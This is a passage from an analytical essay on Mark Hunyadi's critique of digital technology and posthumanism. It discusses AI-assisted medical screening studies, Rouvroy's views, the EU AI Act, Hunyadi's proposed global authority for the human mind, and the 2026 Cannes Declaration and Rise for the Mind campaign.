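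Medicine offers better tests, because researchers can check a doctor's judgment against the disease. Hunyadi's argument also covers medicine, since in 2024 he includes a doctor who gets instant help with a diagnosis among the people whom digital tools accustom to immediate satisfaction. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, radiologists worked with software that scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only the high-risk ones. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Handing part of the judgment to software improved detection: screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI produced no more false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common with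 AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The Swedish trial did not test how well radiologists would do if they lost the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines such a loss at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Because the study was observational, a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. The researchers also did not test whether the skill comes back with practice, as Hunyadi's comparison with a muscle implies it should.

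The two results are compatible, since doctors may do better with AI than they used to and worse when they have to work without it. But finding a tumour is a task with a right answer, and detection rates cannot settle a different sort of question, such as whether a society should leave its old people in the care of robots. The Swedish trial also fits the ethical paradox, because authorities use careful evidence of this kind to approve devices one at a time. Still, anyone who judges a mode of life as a whole must count the cancers that doctors find in time among its effects, and Hunyadi's descriptions of comfort and numbness leave little room for such benefits.

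### Rouvroy on freedom and automatism

An endoscopist's trained eye is itself largely automatic, so it is awkward to contrast free human minds with automatic machines. In *Penser le sujet comme puissance* ("Thinking of the Subject as Potential"), Rouvroy (2017), a legal philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium, argues that people can form new intentions only because they have made many other things automatic. For example, a fluent reader doesn't spell out the letters, and a virtuoso doesn't think about each finger. Some automatisms, such as prejudices, can do harm, but she sees no necessary conflict between automatism and freedom.

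If so, the "automatism of the mind" that Hunyadi deplores can't be bad just because it is automatic. He needs to explain which automatisms free people to do something else and which only keep them clicking. In 2024 Hunyadi, too, uses the example of a pianist to explain why a mind used to digital ease won't go back. An accomplished player, he suggests, would find beginners' pieces just as tiresome. The comparison fits Rouvroy's argument better, since the pianist gained her ease through practice and can do more because of it.

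Rouvroy criticizes government by algorithm. She describes a hiring program that learns from company records that men hold most of the well-paid posts. It then recommends against hiring a woman, and the employer can present the decision as objective. Like Hunyadi, she treats the enthusiasm for such systems as a symptom, which she attributes to a wish to reach reality without having to interpret it. She also anticipates part of his 2024 argument about the mind when she observes that data record only what has happened, and so leave out old dreams and abandoned projects.

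Rouvroy and Hunyadi disagree about what is to blame. Rouvroy blames a lack of courage and lazy thinking, rather than robots or algorithms, for inclining people to hand over governing themselves. She thinks the same algorithms, put to other uses, could make people more alert to new possibilities. Hunyadi's "thoughtlessness" sounds similar, but he attributes it to how societies divide up knowledge and responsibility, which no individual can fix by trying harder.

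### Choice, regulation and the problem of proof

The robot vacuum cleaner also shows that users have more choice than Hunyadi's theory allows. He defines a mode of life by expectations that leave the individual no real choice, yet no bank or employer expects anyone to own one of these machines. People buy them because they like the idea. Hunyadi is describing two different forces, compulsion and attraction, which often occur separately. People may have to use a tax website that attracts nobody, while those drawn to Facebook remain free to leave it. One force can turn into the other, but this has to be shown case by case. A messaging app, for example, may start out as a convenience and become a necessity once the parents at a school organise everything through it.

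The claim that nobody judges the whole is also too strong. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, even if the people concerned would agree to them, and such a ban rests on a judgment about what kind of society Europeans should live in. In his 2024 book, Hunyadi criticises the Union's 2023 declaration on digital rights because it protects people only as connected users and does not address whether they need to be connected. His criticism also applies to much of the Act, since the legislators prohibited a short list of practices and assumed that AI would otherwise spread. But Hunyadi points out that in 2005 France gave constitutional force to a right to live in a healthy environment, so lawmakers can protect a shared condition of life when they choose to.

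The symptom reading is hard to refute. According to the 2015 essay, the posthumanist project has come to seem plausible even to its opponents, so both enthusiasm and hostility seem to confirm the diagnosis. In 2024 Hunyadi says that he prefers to call digital technology a technology of the mind because this description brings out what is most at stake, and that the choice is not a matter of empirical truth or plausibility. This is a fair defense of a definition, but not of the causal claim that living with machines makes people receptive to posthumanism.

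The dates are a problem for that claim. Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and the movement had a world association by 1998, but Hunyadi himself says that the replacement of natural relations by technical ones became really apparent only with the smartphone. He could answer that these ideas stayed marginal until digital life made them plausible. In that case, sympathy for them should be greater among people who have to do almost everything through a screen than among people of the same age and education who don't. If a survey found no difference, Hunyadi would have little reason to call posthumanism a symptom of digital life, but the ethical paradox would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of posthumanism.

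## What Hunyadi proposes and how the book was received

### Why refusal and ethics committees fall short

Hunyadi's remedy addresses the ethical paradox, in which societies protect everyone's rights while nobody judges the resulting way of life. In 2015 Hunyadi called an individual response "vain and illusory" and thought it would even help the system. Someone who gives up her smartphone may live more calmly, but her bank still expects its customers to have one. Refusal changes such expectations only when people coordinate it, for instance when the parents of a school class agree to buy no phones before a certain age.

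Ethics committees do act collectively, but Hunyadi thinks they work from the wrong principles. In the 2024 book, he tells a satirical story about the origin of these principles. A company asks a manager for a charter of digital ethics, and the manager copies a bigger company, which had copied the European Union. The Union, caught unprepared, had borrowed from medical ethics. An American textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made four principles standard in that field: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The Union added only transparency. These principles suit medicine, where a patient can refuse treatment, but Hunyadi thinks they do not suit a technology that transforms the world everybody has to live in.

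Hunyadi wants a political institution rather than an ethics committee with broader responsibilities, because he thinks people can form a common will about their way of life only by acting together.

### A Parliament of modes of life

In 2015 Hunyadi proposed a "Parliament of modes of life", perhaps on a European scale. Its members would consider medicine, computing and telecommunications together and ask what sort of life they jointly produce.

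Hunyadi did not want to wait for a consensus that such a parliament was necessary. He thought such a consensus "totally unreal", given the forces opposed to the parliament, the system's inertia and the passive support of the people it feeds. Supporters would therefore have to impose the parliament through struggle and make democracy move faster than its procedures, negotiations and compromises allow.

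This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that nobody asked ordinary citizens whether they wanted a society full of robots. If the founders imposed a parliament because citizens would not agree to it, they would repeat the fault he criticizes. The members would also come from the same society as everyone else and use the same phones. Hunyadi could answer that people judge better in an assembly, with time to think, than when they are buying a vacuum cleaner. That is plausible, but if people can judge well under good conditions, supporters should be able to persuade them to create those conditions.

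He also leaves the membership, powers and legitimacy of the parliament open. He raises the obvious objections himself, asking whether it would be one more bureaucratic monstrosity, whether politicians or members of civil society would sit in it, who would elect them, and what authority they would have over whom. He replies that anything will do if it helps people act in common, and that the institution must exist first because there will always be time to correct, improve or redesign it. He thinks people who insist on a finished plan will stay inside the routines that keep the system going.

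The European Parliament's history gives this reply some support. It began in 1952 as an assembly of national parliamentarians with few powers, and voters first elected it directly in 1979. But governments founded it by treaty, with the consent of their parliaments, and its early weakness meant mistakes in its design did little damage. A parliament of modes of life that could only publish opinions might start in the same way, though it could hardly redirect whole technical systems, which Hunyadi hopes it would do. If it could ban companion robots from care homes, people would need to know from the first day who its members were and how to remove them. Those who benefited from the first design would also have a reason to resist changing it.

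### The seabed as a model

By 2024 Hunyadi was proposing a worldwide authority concerned with the human mind, rather than his earlier European parliament concerned with modes of life. He models it on the law of the sea. In the 1982 convention signed at Montego Bay, states declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of humanity. Nobody may own it, but states and companies may explore or exploit it under contract with the International Seabed Authority, established in 1994. The Authority must also protect the marine environment, and the convention provides for sharing part of any profits with developing countries. Hunyadi admires the arrangement because states put the needs of the seabed above their own sovereignty. However, he wrongly says that the 2023 treaty on the high seas extended the Authority's powers to genetic resources; that treaty set up its own institutions.

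If the mind were treated as common heritage, no company could monopolise the shaping of people's minds or shape them for its exclusive profit. Hunyadi considers a stricter status, a "common good" that everyone must leave intact, but rejects it as unrealistic. Minds grow by taking in what others teach them and what the world offers, so nobody could or should shield them from all outside influence.

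Hunyadi admits that the Seabed Authority is a flawed example. It has to both protect the seabed and license mining that destroys it, and he cites a 2022 *New York Times* investigation into the influence of mining interests there. He expects an authority for the mind to escape this conflict, because collecting data does not destroy a mind, and a numbed mind can recover. But he gives no reason why such an authority would be safer from industrial influence, and technology companies have far more money than seabed miners. The Seabed Authority's history also counts against his 2015 reply to critics, since its founders gave it contradictory duties that nobody has since reconciled.

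A more serious problem with the analogy is that the deep seabed lies outside every state and has no inhabitants, whereas every mind already belongs to someone. If a person's mind is the common heritage of humanity, other people might seem to have a claim on what that person thinks. Hunyadi avoids this by explaining that he means a general way of relating to the world, not the sum of individual minds. But this leaves the authority with nothing comparable to a mining site to regulate. A mining company needs a permit for a particular stretch of seabed, while a software company reaches millions of people at once, in countries with their own laws, and mostly with its users' agreement.

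States also gave up little when they agreed to share a seabed that few of them could reach, whereas under Hunyadi's scheme they would give up some control over their own markets. The United States never ratified the law of the sea convention, and most of the companies that worry him are American.

### What the declaration would forbid or require

The 2024 book ends with a declaration in eight articles. People would have a right to rest their minds and not to be solicited, and they would be protected from "harmful intrusion", including by digital technology. States would recognise an international authority that could regulate and authorise technologies that affect the mind. They would also support research on the mind that goes beyond the brain, ensure fair access to education and culture, and set up international sanctions for abuses. The articles do not name any product or practice that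 would become illegal.

Parts of the text resemble the charters that Hunyadi mocks. Article 4, like them, requires technologies of the mind to follow transparent ethical principles, respect human rights, benefit humanity and do no harm. It also includes a right that those charters lack, to "natural relations with the world". Hunyadi believes that human beings are technical by nature, so he can't mean relations without tools. The most useful reading would be a right to deal with a person, for instance at a tax office that now accepts only online forms. A court could enforce that right, which would protect people who do not want to be users at all.

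He includes such a right because of his view of education, which for him covers everything that forms a person, not just school. He borrows an example from the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that a taste for the beauty of flowers reflects a world where people have already grown and admired them. A child who met the world only through screens would have less from which to form such tastes. Hunyadi therefore thinks that protecting the mind means protecting its surroundings.

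Hunyadi uses ChatGPT to show what the authority would do. A drug company must test a new molecule and obtain approval before selling it, but OpenAI could release ChatGPT worldwide in late 2022 without any comparable procedure. The authority would have set conditions for the release rather than banning it, and the resulting delay would have given societies time to prepare and to debate what the program was for.

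The comparison with medicines is useful for deciding who should bear the burden of proof, but less useful for judging what a test could find. A drug trial can show whether a drug harms the people who take it. The effects that trouble Hunyadi appear when nearly everyone has adopted a device and begins to expect others to use it, so a trial with a few thousand volunteers would miss most of them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they are visible, changing it has become difficult. An authority could approve products provisionally and review them as they spread, but Hunyadi does not develop this idea.

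He also concedes that the authority would at first have only moral force. Such an authority could not have delayed ChatGPT. He argues that declarations still matter as symbols. Critics have attacked the French Declaration of the Rights of Man on many points, he says, but its authors were surely right to declare it.

### The campaign and the Cannes Declaration

Hunyadi has since tried to turn the proposal into a public cause. On 12 February 2026 he was one of fifteen original signatories of ReImagine Europa's *Cannes Declaration on the Sovereignty of Mind* (2026), issued at the World AI Cannes Festival. The signatories present it as a continuation of the Universal Declaration of the Rights of the Human Mind. Global Solutions Initiative's *Cannes Declaration* (2026), a copy of the text from March, links to UCLouvain's page on that proposal.

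The Cannes signatories are much more specific than Hunyadi was in 2024. They want limits on AI services that simulate intimacy, with no emotional traps or dependency by design. Providers would have to warn users about the risk of dependency and give them an easy way to leave. The signatories also ask for safeguards against hidden manipulation in politics, education and employment, an international agreement on red lines, and more open-source European AI models. They invited public authorities to name concrete measures within twelve months, by February 2027.

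Most of these measures protect people as users, which is the approach Hunyadi criticises in European law. Building more European models would also extend the digital world, and he wants people to question whether that world is necessary. The signatories come closest to his concern when they say that nobody should engineer AI services to replace social interaction. Such a rule could apply to a care home's companion robot even if every resident had consented to the robot.

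DataEthics.eu's *Cannes declaration on the sovereignty of the mind* lists Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, among its signatories. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, objected that commercial media and advertising have long manipulated thought on a large scale. The signatories' best answer is that a chatbot, unlike an advertisement, learns from what people confide to it and can tailor its influence to each of them. That difference is a reason for special rules on chatbots, though it does not excuse manipulation by advertisers.

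On 9 March 2026 Hunyadi launched his own campaign, Rise for the Mind, with a petition for a universal declaration. The campaign's *A Declaration, what for?* argues that a life made of "functional behaviors" and run by algorithms is compatible with every existing individual right. The campaign uses this ethical paradox to argue for a change in international law that would add a new tier to human rights.

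Hunyadi's petition, *IA : Levons-nous pour protéger l'esprit humain* (2026), is gentler than his 2024 book. He writes that the aim is to give innovation direction, not to slow it, although the authority he proposed would have deliberately delayed ChatGPT. The softer wording may attract more people, but it obscures the delay he had openly accepted.

According to Rise for the Mind's *Our Teams*, three of the five steering committee members come from In Principo, a firm that helps organisations work collaboratively. A separate ethics and scientific committee includes the writer Giuliano da Empoli, the media economist Nathalie Sonnac and the computer scientist Hugues Bersini. The campaign has respectable academic support, but its public following was small at the start. On 24 April the petition page showed the figure 414, apparently the number of signatures.

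### Reviews, citations and audiences

None of this activity responds to *Le temps du posthumanisme*. The campaign traces its idea to books Hunyadi published in 2023 and 2024, and neither the petition nor the Cannes Declaration mentions posthumanism.

Web searches found no substantial review of the 2018 book, including in the dailies *Le Temps* and *La Libre* and the journals *Études*, *Esprit* and *Futuribles*. They can easily miss reviews in subscription journals, and the academic platforms Cairn and OpenEdition may still hold one. The *Bulletin d'anthropologie philosophique*, a 46-page survey of recent literature that appeared in the *Revue des sciences philosophiques et théologiques* in 2021, is a promising place to look. Its subject is close to Hunyadi's: how to think about the human being at a time when the human is disappearing into the living world and the machine. But the library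 record does not list the books under review, so it is not known whether the survey covers his.

The book did reach some people outside philosophy, through the *Le Soir* interview and the INSEAD talk, which was open to the public. In the Lycée François Ier account, a student writes that audience members agreed with Hunyadi to varying degrees in a closing debate, but doesn't record their objections. The account is evidence of interest in the subject, but not of how well his argument answered those objections.

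The clearest citations of the book are Hunyadi's own, in his articles of 2018 and 2020 and in the 2024 footnote. The footnote lists it with Olivier Rey's *Leurres et malheurs du transhumanisme*, another French criticism of transhumanism from 2018. By 2024 Hunyadi treated the case against posthumanism as one he had already made, and wrote instead about the digital technology that people actually use.
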